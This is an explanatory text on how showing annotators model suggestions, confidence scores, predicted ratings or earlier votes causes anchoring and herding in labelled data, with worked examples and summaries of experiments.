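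For each interview, the experts who saw suggestions were different from those who labelled it blind. Francis, Leuzinger and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT, why can’t anyone afford a house?*, instead had the same annotators label social media comments about the housing market unaided in the first round and correct a language model's drafts in the second. They labelled how worried the writer was, which factors affected the cost of housing and what the writer thought was making things better or worse.

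Agreement was much higher in the second round, when annotators saw the drafts, and they also used the labels in different proportions and combinations. The model's own labels did not change in similar ways, so it is unlikely that the second round's comments were just about different things. Practice is harder to rule out, because everyone worked unaided first and may have developed a common understanding of the labels by the second round. However, working unaided first also meant that the drafts could not have influenced the blind labels.

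Agreement also rose with drafts in the Czech treebank and ambiguous-video experiments, where the order of work did not favour the drafts.

### Two pathologists whose agreement barely changed

The main evidence against anchoring comes from *Digital Registrar*, in which two pathologists redid 196 of their 893 reports without drafts. Their average kappa with drafts was 0.844 across 41 kinds of information, and the average difference in kappa with and without drafts was only 0.015. Of 93 comparisons, 14 favoured working with drafts, 7 favoured working without them, and the rest showed no change. The researchers concluded that the drafts did not systematically anchor the annotators.

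A small change in kappa is weaker evidence than it seems, because agreement that is already high has little room to rise. If blind labels match the suggestion as often as they match each other (q = A), the formula for agreement simplifies, and the assisted kappa is

λ² + (1 − λ²) × blind kappa.

Suppose that the drafts raised kappa from 0.829 to 0.844. Then λ² = 0.015/0.171, or about 0.09, and λ is about 0.3. The pathologists could therefore have copied almost a third of the model's labels without changing their kappa by more than 0.015. This calculation is rough because it combines averages over many kinds of information, but it shows that kappa detects copying poorly when annotators already agree.

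Clear categories probably explain part of the result. The schema follows the reporting standards of the College of American Pathologists, and many of the answers are written in the report, such as whether the cancer has reached a lymph node. Pathologists who read the same statement should give the same label with or without a draft. In the vaccination and housing studies, by contrast, annotators had to interpret what someone meant. The experts in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* also agreed far more on texts that were easy to classify. But detailed guidelines did not fully protect Berzak's annotators from anchoring, and they still left many of the parsers' errors in place.

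Expertise is a less convincing explanation. Choi's policy specialists knew their field well but still moved a long way towards GPT-4's labels, and Berzak's students had months of experience with the same task they were tested on. Pathologists may still be better protected than either group, because they are trained to read these reports in a shared way. The pathology study cannot show this, since it had no annotators with less experience for comparison.

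Memory is the most serious problem. The pathologists had already labelled the 196 reports with the model's drafts in front of them, and the paper mentions no waiting period before they labelled them again. Kappa stayed the same in 72 of 93 comparisons, which fits this explanation. The reports covered ten organs, with about 20 reports each, so a single changed label would usually alter kappa. The pathologists must therefore have given almost the same answers the second time, either because the answers were obvious or because they remembered them. Someone who has corrected hundreds of drafts might also have picked up the model's tendencies, as the participants did in Vicente and Matute's experiments.

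The study is good evidence that these two pathologists gave consistent labels, but it cannot show whether they did so because the reports were clear or because they remembered the answers. They were also co-authors of the paper and knew what the comparison was meant to test. Having two other pathologists label the same 196 reports without drafts would largely answer this question.

The model's headline accuracy of 92% may also be inflated, because it was measured against gold labels that the pathologists made by correcting drafts. If the model scored about as well on the 196 reports against blind labels from new annotators as against the corrected drafts, there would be little reason to think the 92% was inflated.

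### Telling better agreement from borrowed agreement

Suggestions can raise agreement by making more labels correct, since a good suggestion may remind annotators of a rule or prevent slips of attention. Higher agreement between annotators who saw the same suggestions could reflect either this improvement or copying. Measuring their agreement with an annotator who saw no suggestions can often distinguish the two.

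In the copying model, an assisted annotator and a blind one agree with probability λq + (1 − λ)A. The λ² term is gone, because only one of them has seen the suggestion. The table shows what happens with annotators who are right 81.6% of the time when blind and copy half the time:

| Accuracy of the model | Two blind annotators agree | Two assisted annotators agree | One blind and one assisted agree | Accuracy of assisted labels |
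|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 71% |
| 81.6% | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 82% |
| 95% | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 88% |

Agreement between the two assisted annotators rises in every row, including the one where their labels get much worse. Their agreement with the blind annotator falls when their labels get worse, stays the same when the labels are equally good, and rises when they improve. If agreement rises a lot among assisted annotators but not between assisted and blind annotators, the gain probably comes only from the assisted annotators having seen the same draft.

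The comparison needs enough items. With 200 items, sampling error alone would typically move an agreement rate of 0.70 by about 3 percentage points, almost as much as the gain in the last row. The comparison can also mislead if blind annotators share the model's mistakes, for example by misreading the same ambiguous sentences. An assisted annotator who copies those mistakes will then agree more with blind colleagues, even though the labels are no more accurate. A project can reduce both problems by checking accuracy directly against carefully adjudicated blind labels.

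A project without blind labels can give different annotators drafts from different models. Suppose two models are each 81.6% accurate and make independent errors, and annotators copy the draft half the time. Two people who saw the same draft would agree on 77.5% of items, and two who saw different drafts would agree on 70%. The 7.5-point gap comes entirely from sharing a draft. In practice the gap will understate copying, because models tend to make some of the same errors, as the two parsers did.

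Different drafts also help check a model's score. If the model beats a rival on labels made from its own drafts, the project can test both on labels made from the rival's drafts. If the lead reverses, as it did for Turbo and RBG, it reflects the labels more than the models. This test will not reveal errors that both models share, so the safest score still comes from labels that several people make without seeing any drafts. The bias from drafts becomes harder to undo if developers also train the next version of the model on the assisted labels.

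When a task has no single right answer, agreement between blind and assisted annotators measures only how closely the assisted labels resemble what people would have chosen on their own. A drop in agreement does not prove that the assisted labels are wrong.

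## Deciding whether to show confidence scores and predicted ratings

A labelling screen can show two kinds of number beside an item. A confidence score, such as the 0.70 attached to the Date label for "27" in the Label Studio example, indicates how likely a suggestion is to be right. A predicted rating, such as 4 out of 5 for the quality of a chatbot's answer, is an answer the annotator can copy. Some numbers are both. A toxicity score of 0.9 may be the model's confidence that a comment is toxic, but an annotator rating toxicity from 0 to 1 can also copy it as the rating.

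### When a confidence score is informative

Confidence scores help an annotator only if the model's errors are concentrated among its low-confidence labels. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) calls this property metacognitive sensitivity. Suppose a model labels 100 items and gets 80 right, with high confidence on 70 items and low confidence on 30. An annotator who is right 80% of the time accepts all the high-confidence labels and judges the other 30 items alone, getting 24 of those right. The accuracy of the finished labels depends on where the model's 20 errors are:

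| Where the model's errors are | High-confidence labels that are right (of 70) | Low-confidence labels that are right (of 30) | Accuracy of finished labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly at low confidence | 67 | 13 | 91% |
| Spread evenly | 56 | 24 | 80% |
| Mostly at high confidence | 52 | 28 | 76% |

Without scores, the annotator would get 80% of the items right, either by accepting every suggestion or by judging every item alone. The scores therefore raise accuracy by 11 points in the top row and lower it by 4 in the bottom row. The gain would be smaller if the same items confused both the model and the annotator. If the annotator got only 60% of the low-confidence items right, the 91% would fall to 85%.

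Developers often check whether a model is calibrated, meaning, for example, that labels with a score of 0.9 are right 90% of the time. Calibrated scores don't always help people decide which labels to check. A model that is right 80% of the time and gives every label a score of 0.8 is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't show which labels are more likely to be wrong.

Confidence scores that are reliable on one task may not be reliable on another. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) tested a cheap type of model that returns a confidence score with every label. The labels it was confident about reached the target accuracy of 85% on only 6 of 14 tasks, and its scores were not lower on the tasks where it was least accurate. Reliability also depends on how the score is produced. This model's probabilities were better calibrated than the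 confidence that 16 of 19 other models stated when asked. The other three were frontier models from one company.

Before showing scores to anyone, a project should therefore compare them with blind labels from its own task. With 100 high-confidence items, a measured accuracy of 90% has a standard error of 3 points. That is precise enough to rule out a model like the one in the bottom row, which is right on only 74% of its high-confidence labels.

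### Experiments that altered predicted ratings

Film and music sites often predict how many stars a user will give something, then ask the user to rate it. Researchers can raise or lower the prediction and see whether the user's rating moves in the same direction.

Cosley and colleagues tested the effect of displayed predictions on users of the film site MovieLens in *Is seeing believing?* (2003). In one experiment, users re-rated films while looking at a "prediction" that was actually their own earlier rating, either unchanged or moved up or down by one point. According to Sami's lecture slides, *Explanations and Interface Variations* (2009), users repeated their earlier rating about 60% of the time, and more often when the prediction was accurate. When the researchers had altered the prediction, users tended to move towards it. Some ratings changed from negative to positive or the reverse,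 according to Innovations Report's *Good ratings gone bad*. In another experiment, users rated films they had not rated before, and their ratings leaned towards the prediction whether or not it was skewed.

Users in the first experiment may have seen the films long before, and may have relied on the prediction because they did not remember the films well. Every alteration was one point, so the experiment could not show whether a larger one would have had more effect. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues avoided both problems in the three laboratory experiments they report in *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects*.

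In the first, 206 people watched the same episode of a television comedy and rated it from 1 to 5. Most of them also saw a supposed personal prediction of 1.5 or 4.5, which the researchers had assigned at random. People who saw no prediction gave an average of 3.22. The others gave:

| When the prediction appeared | Average after 1.5 | Average after 4.5 | Shift per displayed point |
|---|---|---|---|
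| Before the episode | 2.78 | 3.48 | 0.23 |
| After the episode | 2.88 | 3.43 | 0.18 |
| Before, from a system still being tested | 2.83 | 3.08 | 0.08 |

The prediction had about the same effect when people saw it after the episode, so it probably influenced how they chose a rating rather than how they experienced the show. Moving a predicted rating to the end of a text, just before the rating field, would therefore probably not reduce anchoring.

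The researchers concluded that people discounted a prediction from a system "in its early stages of development". This fits the idea that people treat a number as a hint, and *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?*, the journal version from 2013, also reports that the effect depends on how reliable the system seems. But the evidence in the table is weak. Average ratings after high and low predictions differed by 0.70 points for the ordinary system and 0.25 for the unfinished one. The 0.45-point difference between those gaps has a standard error of about 0.35, so it could easily be chance. Describing a model as unreliable also does not always make people trust it less. In *Human-in-the-Loop Annotation for Image-Based Engagement Estimation* (2025), annotators rated a model as accurate even though the researchers had misled them into thinking it was unreliable.

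In their second experiment, Adomavicius and colleagues built a working recommender and showed people its real prediction for a show, or that prediction raised or lowered by 1.5 points. Measured relative to the real prediction, ratings were 0.52 points higher after raised predictions than after lowered ones. With unaltered predictions, the average was the same as when no prediction was shown. Unaltered predictions may still have biased individual ratings, because predictions that are too high for some people and too low for others can shift every rating without changing the average.

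The third experiment tested whether larger alterations have larger effects. Sixty-one people rated jokes while seeing predicted ratings that were either accurate or wrong by 0.5, 1 or 1.5 points, up or down. The effect grew roughly in proportion to the alteration, by about 0.35 points for each point. With the largest alterations, ratings averaged 0.53 points above or below the real prediction. As with the wheel of fortune, some of this effect may come from people copying the displayed number outright, rather than from everyone moving partway towards it.

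A project that shows annotators its model's predicted ratings when collecting theirs will overestimate the model's accuracy. If a prediction is one point away from the rating an annotator would have given without seeing it, and the rating moves 0.35 points towards it, the measured error is 0.65 points.

It is also hard to remove the effect afterwards. People respond too differently for subtracting an average shift to work. In the joke experiment, the correlation between alteration and rating ranged from −0.27 for one person to 0.87 for another. *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* tested a correction algorithm and found the approach "very problematic", probably because the effect varies so much between people and items.

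Predicted ratings also affect how much people will pay. *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2022) describes experiments in which people named their own price for songs. Raising a song's predicted rating by one star raised the price people would pay by almost 20%, even when they had to listen to a sample first. The evidence for anchoring effects on prices in general is mixed, but people in these experiments had a reason to take the number seriously, since it was supposedly a prediction of their own taste.

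### Changing the format of a predicted rating

If a predicted rating has to be on the screen, its format makes some difference. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Recommender System Biases*, compared seven displays, using predictions for jokes that they had raised or lowered by one star. These are the gaps between ratings after raised and lowered predictions:

| Display | Gap in ratings (points) |
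|---|---|
| Precise number | 0.80 |
| Vague number | 0.77 |
| Stars only | 0.67 |
| Stars with a number | 0.60 |
| Precise graphic | 0.49 |
| Vague graphic | 0.48 |
| Binary verdict | 0.45 |

Replacing the number with a graphic reduced the gap by more than a third, while making the prediction vaguer hardly changed it. A follow-up experiment suggests that graphics help mainly because people cannot copy them directly onto a numerical scale. The gap was 0.70 for graphics and 0.79 for numbers when the display and the response used the same format, and 0.49 or 0.55 when the formats differed.

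No display format removed the anchoring effect, but leaving out the predicted ratings did. In an experiment described in the 2022 overview, a list of top recommendations had no discernible effect on later ratings when it showed only the items, but had the usual effect when it also showed their predicted ratings. This result is useful for rating tasks but less relevant to choosing a category, because a list of likely labels gives the annotator answers to copy even without numbers.

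### Newer experiments on confidence and explanations

Recent experiments on AI-assisted decisions have mostly found that explanations do little to help people decide when to follow the AI. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were about equally confident in their decisions, and said they relied on the AI about equally, whether they saw an explanation of its verdict, an explanation of its uncertainty or no explanation. The AI's certainty had a small effect on their confidence, which averaged about 0.2 points higher on a scale from 1 to 7 when the AI was more certain. Whether the AI's advice was correct made less difference to their confidence.

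*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) studied parole decisions. Participants agreed with the AI 58.9% of the time without fairness explanations and 56.6% with them, a difference that chance could easily explain.

Explanations may work better when people can check them. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied people answering questions with AI help and found that explanations citing specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching to the AI's answer by 12%. The AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched. An annotation tool could similarly highlight the sentence that supports a suggested label, which the annotator could check quickly. But the highlight may also draw attention away from a sentence that contradicts the label.

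In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people's accuracy was 37.0% when they answered alone, 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer and 48.8% after they then saw an explanation, while their confidence rose. The researchers had told them that the AI was right about 76% of the time, so they would have done far better by always following it. In the copying model, the rise from 37.0% to 49.8% corresponds to a copying rate of about a third. The odds that people switched answers fell by about 42% for each extra point of confidence in their first answer.

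Long explanations can mislead people. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) reports experiments by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 people, in which longer explanations made people more confident in the AI's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Results for confidence scores are more mixed. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), displaying the AI's confidence led people to follow it more when it was right and less when it was wrong, whereas detailed reasoning did not immediately change their reliance. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) reviews earlier studies with less favourable results. In one, the scores barely affected trust. In another, they made trust more accurate, but this was not enough to improve joint decisions.

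A displayed score can also change how sure people are of themselves. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that people's self-confidence moved towards the AI's. This helped overconfident people when the AI was less sure than they were, but made their overconfidence worse when the AI was even surer. Some projects ask annotators how certain they are so that a second person can check the doubtful labels. If the model's confidence is on the screen, the answers will partly repeat it, and confident errors will be less likely to get a second check.

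### Giving people more time where the model is unsure

A project can also use confidence scores to decide how long annotators spend on each item. Rastogi and colleagues first tested whether extra time reduces anchoring. They showed 47 people students' records alongside an AI's predictions and asked them to predict whether each student would pass a class. Participants had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per student and could not move on early. In 8 of the 36 cases, the researchers had reversed a correct AI prediction. Participants rejected 48% of the reversed predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25.

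This seems to conflict with the time-pressure studies by Röseler and colleagues, which found no effect of haste on anchoring. The findings probably differ because people can use extra seconds to read more of a student's record, but not to learn new facts about the length of a river. The result is also somewhat uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.1 to 1.8 percentage points per second. The reversed predictions came from cases the AI had originally got right, so they may have been easier to recognise as wrong than its real mistakes.

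In a second experiment, the researchers gave people 25 seconds per item when the AI's confidence was low and 10 seconds when it was high, which averages 14.5 seconds if 30% of items have low confidence. Overall accuracy was about the same as with other ways of dividing the time, but people who were also told the AI's confidence, to explain the time limits, were better at rejecting wrong predictions made with low confidence. The disadvantage is that people have the least time to catch confident errors. With the model in the bottom row of the calibration table, 18 of the 20 errors would be among the rushed items.

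### Does a score weaken the pull?

Some designers propose showing confidence scores or alternative labels so that annotators are less inclined to accept the model's first choice. Low scores may well have this effect, but high scores can make annotators more inclined to accept it. Suppose annotators copy half of a model's labels when they see no scores, but copy 80% of the high-confidence labels and 20% of the low-confidence ones when they do. For the 100 items in the calibration table, showing scores then raises the number of copied labels from 50 to 62. Yet accuracy rises from 80% to about 87% if the model's errors are mostly at low confidence, and falls to about 78% if they are mostly at high confidence.

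So scores can increase anchoring overall and still improve the labels. This may help explain why experiments with different models and tasks got different results. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that people relied too much on overconfident models. But *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* also cites a study in which overstating an AI's confidence made people more accurate. That could happen when people follow a good model too rarely, as they did when they reached only 49.8% accuracy with an AI that was 76% accurate. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) reports that high confidence can fail to persuade people when the AI makes an accusation.

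Showing alternative labels is more likely to weaken the pull of any one label, because it reminds the annotator that other answers exist. Annotators in the ImageNet study by Tsipras and colleagues selected far fewer labels when they had to compare several than when they saw each one alone. But annotators can also anchor on the list as a whole. Levy and colleagues found that annotators often failed to search further when the correct medical term was missing from a list that was usually reliable.

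### Choosing what to display

Hiding confidence scores and predicted ratings is safest when the labels will serve as a test set, when the ratings are matters of taste or preference, or when nobody has checked the scores on the task. A project can still use the hidden scores to send low-confidence items to a second annotator or allow more time for them, as long as it also samples some high-confidence items to look for errors.

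If a check with blind labels shows that low-confidence suggestions are worse, a coarse band such as "check carefully" is reasonable. A band gives annotators all they need to decide where to look harder, and they cannot copy it into a rating field. Its vagueness is not a reason to use it, since the vague number in the joke experiment had almost as strong an anchoring effect as the precise one. Annotators may come to treat every item without a warning as safe, so the project should occasionally measure how many wrong suggestions they accept among those items.

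A ranked list of suggestions suits tasks with hundreds of possible labels, where annotators spend most of their time finding the right one. The list is better without scores, and searching beyond it should be as easy as choosing from it.

Showing the score only after annotators give a first answer adds a step to every item, and annotators who are sure of a wrong answer may refuse to change it. But the project gets a blind label for each item as well as the revised one, so it can count how often annotators corrected a wrong answer after seeing the score and how often they replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

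## Deciding whether raters may see earlier ratings or votes

Many projects collect several labels for each item, and some let later raters see what earlier ones chose. Raters who can see earlier ratings tend to converge on them, which researchers call herding. Unlike a model's suggestion, the displayed ratings change as raters add their own, so an early mistake can spread as each rater influences the next.

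### How two wrong labels can decide the rest

Even careful raters can herd. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, showed that herding can result from correct reasoning. An informational cascade begins when a person's best choice is to follow those before them, regardless of what their own information suggests.

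Suppose raters decide one after another whether a comment is a threat. Threats and harmless comments are equally common, and each rater's private impression is right two times in three, independently of the others. Raters see all earlier labels but not the reasons for them, and they go with their own impression when the evidence is evenly balanced.

The comment is a threat, but the first two raters both have the wrong impression, which happens with probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. Both label it "no". The third rater thinks "yes", and has to weigh that impression against two earlier ones:

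- If the truth is no: 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/3 = 4/27
- If the truth is yes: 1/3 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/27

"No" is twice as likely as "yes", so the third rater should also answer "no". The fourth rater knows that the third would have answered "no" with either impression, so learns nothing from the third label. The fourth rater is therefore in the same position as the third, and every later rater who reasons correctly will also ignore a contrary impression.

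If the first two raters disagree, their labels cancel out and the third starts afresh. A cascade therefore begins with the first pair to agree. Since a pair is right with probability 4/9 and wrong with probability 1/9, one cascade in five is wrong, however many raters follow. (Bikhchandani and colleagues assume that undecided raters toss a coin, which raises the share of wrong cascades to two in seven.)

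| | Blind raters | Raters who see earlier labels |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of 5 is right | 79% | 77% |
| Majority of 21 is right | 94% | 80% |
| All 5 agree | 14% | 56% |
| Label is right when all 5 agree | 97% | 80% |

Letting a panel of five raters see earlier votes reduces its accuracy very little. The bigger problem is that the panel's unanimous labels look much more certain than they are, so a project that sends only disputed items to an expert will miss most of the errors.

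When raters can see earlier labels, a more accurate first rater can make the final label less accurate. If the first rater is right 70% of the time and the others two-thirds of the time, the second rater should copy the first even when they disagree, and so should everyone after them. The final label is then always the first rater's and is right 70% of the time, compared with 80% if the first rater were only as accurate as the others. The most experienced annotator should therefore not go first when labels are visible.

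Cascades are also fragile, because even a long one rests on little information. In the example, ten "no" labels in a row reflect only two raters' own impressions, so the odds in favour of "no" are 4 to 1. A rater who disagrees and is right more than 80% of the time should trust their own impression. But if they believed the ten labels were independent, they would put the odds at 1,024 to 1 and label "no" as well.

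Bikhchandani and colleagues compare seeing only other people's decisions with seeing their private information as well. In the second case, contrary impressions accumulate, and a long enough run of them will change people's behaviour. A labelling tool can come close to the second case by asking raters to record their own impression before it shows them anyone else's.

Anderson and Holt tested the theory in a laboratory in 1997. One urn held two balls marked *a* and one marked *b*, and the other held one *a* and two *b*. The experimenters chose an urn at random, and each participant privately saw one ball drawn from it, then publicly guessed which urn it was. A ball therefore indicated the correct urn two times in three, like the impressions in the example. Cascades formed in most of the rounds where the early guesses made one possible, and some settled on the wrong urn. But the participants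 knew exactly how informative each ball was, while annotators can only guess how reliable their colleagues are.

Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, repeated the experiment and added a version that rewarded people for conforming to others' reports, which also produced substantial cascades. Projects that pay or rank annotators by their agreement with colleagues create a similar incentive, so they should at least hide those colleagues' labels.

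### Votes on comments and songs

Muchnik, Aral and Taylor studied herding on a real website where readers could vote comments up or down. They gave 4,049 new comments an arbitrary up-vote and 1,942 an arbitrary down-vote, and left another 95,290 alone, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Science Shows How Reddit Users Are Like Sheep*. The next person to see a comment was 32% more likely to vote it up if it had received an arbitrary up-vote, MIT News reports. Comments given an arbitrary up-vote finished with scores 25% higher on average.

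The false down-votes had no such lasting effect. They attracted more down-votes, but also more up-votes from people who seemed to be correcting them, and the two responses cancelled out (Taylor, 2013, *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*). Duncan Watts, who has run similar experiments, suggested to MIT News that the asymmetry might reflect a general habit of positive voting on that site.

A later experiment supports his caution. In *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, Glenski and Weninger (2016) added random votes to posts and comments on Reddit, where users rate links and discussions. An up-vote raised a post's final score by 11% on average, and a down-vote lowered it by 5%. A down-vote lowered a comment's final score by 37%, while an up-vote made no significant difference. It would therefore be unwise to assume that raters correct unfair criticism but not unfair praise.

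Some of the effect on Reddit may occur without anyone changing their opinion. The site ranks posts and comments by score, so an early down-vote can move a comment where fewer people see it. The site Muchnik and colleagues studied did not rank comments this way, but readers could choose whether to vote. Taylor reports that the false votes led to more voting, with little sign that they attracted different kinds of voters, and that changed opinions explained at least part of the effect. Changes in opinion matter most for annotation because raters usually have to label every item they receive.

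The website experiments show how one false vote changes an average score. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, instead tested what would happen if the same process ran several times. They offered 48 unknown songs to 14,341 people, who could listen to them, rate them and download them. Some people saw only the names of the songs and bands. The others were split into eight "worlds", which all started with zero downloads, and also saw how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song.

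In all eight worlds, popular songs were more popular, and unpopular songs less popular, than among people who chose independently. Which songs succeeded also varied between worlds. Songs that did best among independent listeners rarely did badly, and those that did worst rarely did well, but the rest could have almost any result. The gap in popularity and the variation between worlds were both larger in a second experiment, which listed the songs in order of popularity instead of randomly.

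Nobody inside a single world could have noticed how much the first few listeners had influenced the results, which is worrying for labelling. People there seemed to agree about which songs were good, as Salganik and colleagues point out, and the agreement would have looked like evidence of shared taste. A project that displays earlier ratings while collecting preference ratings has a similar problem. It can only find out how much its results depend on the first few raters by starting again with a new group.

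A false majority can have a lasting effect as well. For *Leading the Herd astray*, researchers inverted the true popularity of songs in a market with 12,207 participants. *Leading the Herd astray* reports that for most songs the false popularity became real over time. (Claims about what most people prefer can also sway language models used as judges.)

### Estimates made with sight of others' answers

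Songs have no correct ranking, so these results cannot show whether herding makes judgments less accurate. *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) used questions with known answers, such as the number of murders in Switzerland in 2006. In groups of twelve, 144 students gave five successive estimates on each question and were paid for accuracy. Depending on the question, students learned nothing about the others' estimates between rounds, saw the group's average or saw every individual estimate.

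Seeing other answers made the estimates much more alike without significantly reducing the error of the group's combined estimate. The true value also ended up nearer the edge of the group's range of estimates, and people became more confident. An outsider consulting the twelve people after the fifth round could therefore have mistaken their agreement and confidence for accuracy.

Farrell (2011), in *Social influence benefits the wisdom of individuals in the crowd*, objected that the individuals had improved. Both sides can be right, because of an identity that Lorenz and colleagues use:

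error of the group's average = average individual error − spread of the estimates

Errors and spread are measured here as squared distances. Suppose three raters score a chatbot's answer 2, 4 and 9 out of 10, and the correct score is 4. Their average is 5, so the group's error is 1. The average individual error is (4 + 0 + 25)/3, or 9.7, and the spread around the average is (9 + 1 + 16)/3, or 8.7. If each rater then sees the average and moves halfway towards it, the scores become 3.5, 4.5 and 7. The average individual error falls to 3.2 and the spread to 2.2, but the average is still 5, so the group's error is still 1.

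Rauhut, Lorenz and colleagues (2011), in *Reply to Farrell*, accept that individuals improved and use the identity to explain why. They are concerned about people who later rely on the group without realising that its members have influenced one another. A labelling project that keeps one person's rating per item may benefit from letting that person see the others' ratings, but a project that averages all the ratings may gain nothing from it.

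Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2014), in *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*, ran a similar experiment with 16 questions, but let people talk. Participants first answered alone, then chatted online for 90 seconds in groups of eight to ten, where they could see each other's estimates and give reasons. Their second estimates were significantly more accurate on 75% of the questions. People who answered twice without discussion did not improve significantly on any question.

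This is good evidence that discussion helps individuals, and the exchange of reasons may explain why it worked so well. But the 75% refers to individuals' errors, which would fall even if everyone just moved towards the average, so it does not conflict with what Lorenz and colleagues found about groups.

Groups sometimes improve too. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues' *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people, including those by Lorenz and Gürçay. The outcome depended on how the first, independent estimates were distributed. When a few people had guessed far too high, groups in which some members had more influence than others tended to do better, probably because that influence limited the damage from extreme guesses. When the first estimates were closer to a bell curve, more equal influence was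 better.

A labelling project that uses ratings from 1 to 5 has less to gain from showing raters earlier ratings than a project that collects open-ended estimates, because no rating can be a thousand times too large. It can also limit the effect of outliers by taking the median of blind ratings.

### Why votes behave differently from numbers

Raters choosing between "toxic" and "not toxic" cannot compromise on a value in between, as they could with a numeric rating. Becker, Guilbeault and Smith (2021), in *The Crowd Classification Problem*, argue that seeing other votes therefore tends to enlarge the initial majority, whether or not it is right. Raters in the majority have little reason to switch, so most of those who switch come from the minority.

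The effect can occur even if people discuss numbers before they vote. In an example from the paper, a committee must decide whether building a database would cost more than buying one for $100,000. The true cost of building is below that. After discussion, the committee's average estimate falls from $132,500 to $120,000, which is closer to the truth, but the share voting for the wrong option rises from 60% to 80%, because two members who had estimated less than $100,000 move towards the others and end up above it. The same could happen in a project that converts quality scores into "acceptable" and "unacceptable". Becker and colleagues found that majorities often grew in this way in a new experiment and in data from three earlier ones, and they recommend independence for groups that decide by voting.

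Showing raters earlier votes can raise the accuracy of individual labels without improving the final ones. Suppose five raters are each right 70% of the time, independently, and then everyone in the minority switches to the majority label. Individual accuracy rises from 70% to 84%, but the majority label was already right on 84% of the items, and the switching doesn't change it. The project also loses its record of which items divided the raters, which are the items most worth checking.

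The minority can win if it has enough influence. In Becker and colleagues' model, the majority tends to grow as long as the ratio of majority to minority voters exceeds the ratio of an average minority voter's influence to an average majority voter's. In a 4 to 1 vote, the dissenter would need more than four times the influence of each of the others. An annotator who can point to a sentence that everyone else overlooked might have that much influence, but one who only casts a vote will not.

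### How many independent raters a panel is worth

Statisticians have a simple way to express the cost of shared errors. If each rater's error has variance σ² and any two raters' errors have correlation ρ, the average of n ratings has an error variance of σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. The average of m independent ratings has a variance of σ²/m. Setting these equal gives the number of independent raters that the panel is worth:

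n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For five raters with ρ = 0.3, this is 5/2.2, or about 2.3.

| Number of raters | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 6.9 | 3.0 | 1.9 |

If raters' errors have a correlation of ρ, a panel of any size is equivalent to at most 1/ρ independent raters. At ρ = 0.3, going from five raters to twenty quadruples the cost but adds the equivalent of less than one independent rater. Keeping five raters and reducing the correlation to 0.1 would add more.

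Blind raters also have correlated errors, because ambiguous items mislead many people in the same way. A project should therefore compare the correlation with and without visible ratings, rather than assume that hiding ratings will reduce it to zero. The formula is only a rough guide for categorical labels, because it applies to averages.

Showing raters the first rating makes the panel's average less precise, whereas sharing the group's average after they have rated blind mainly distorts the estimate of how reliable that average is. Suppose five raters have independent errors of equal size, and raters two to five each move halfway towards the first rater's score. The first rater's error now has a weight of 0.6 in the average, which is only as precise as the average of 2.5 independent raters. If all five rate blind and then move halfway towards the group's average, the average does not change,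 so it is as precise as before. But the scores are only half as spread out, so a standard error calculated from them will be half as large as it should be.

### Second annotators, adjudicators and discussion

A second annotator who sees the first label is a reviewer, so the project should not count the result as a second vote. Reviewing can work well. Berzak's judges preferred analyses that one person had made and another had corrected. But agreement between annotator and reviewer doesn't measure quality. If the first annotator is right 80% of the time and the reviewer approves everything, they agree on every label even though 20% are wrong. A reviewer who fixes half of those errors without introducing new ones raises accuracy to 90% but lowers agreement to 90%. To measure agreement, the project needs a sample that both people have labeled blind.

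Adjudicators, who settle disagreements, often see how many annotators chose each label. The value of these counts depends on whether the annotators could see each other's labels. Suppose an adjudicator who is right 90% of the time disagrees with five annotators who each have a two-in-three chance of being right. If the five labelled blind, their unanimous vote favours their answer by 32 to 1, which outweighs the adjudicator's own 9 to 1. If they could see each other's labels and a cascade formed, with later annotators following earlier ones, the vote favours their answer by only 4 to 1, and the adjudicator should overrule it. The adjudicator cannot tell which case applies from a 5–0 count alone.

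It is safest for adjudicators to make a provisional decision after seeing the competing labels and any reasons for them, but not the vote count or the annotators' names. The tool can then show the count of blind votes and let the adjudicator reconsider. Recording both decisions shows how often the count changed the adjudicator's mind. Adjudicators should also receive some unanimous items, since annotators can all make the same mistake. On matters of taste, there may be no error to settle, so the project should keep the distribution of blind votes.

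Discussion is most useful after blind labelling. The Delphi method, a procedure for consulting experts, has a suitable structure. People answer independently, a moderator circulates the answers and reasons anonymously, and everyone answers again. Gürçay and colleagues cite a review by Rowe and Wright in which Delphi groups did better than independent ones in most studies. They also cite an experiment by Best in which sharing reasons as well as statistics produced more accurate answers than sharing statistics alone.

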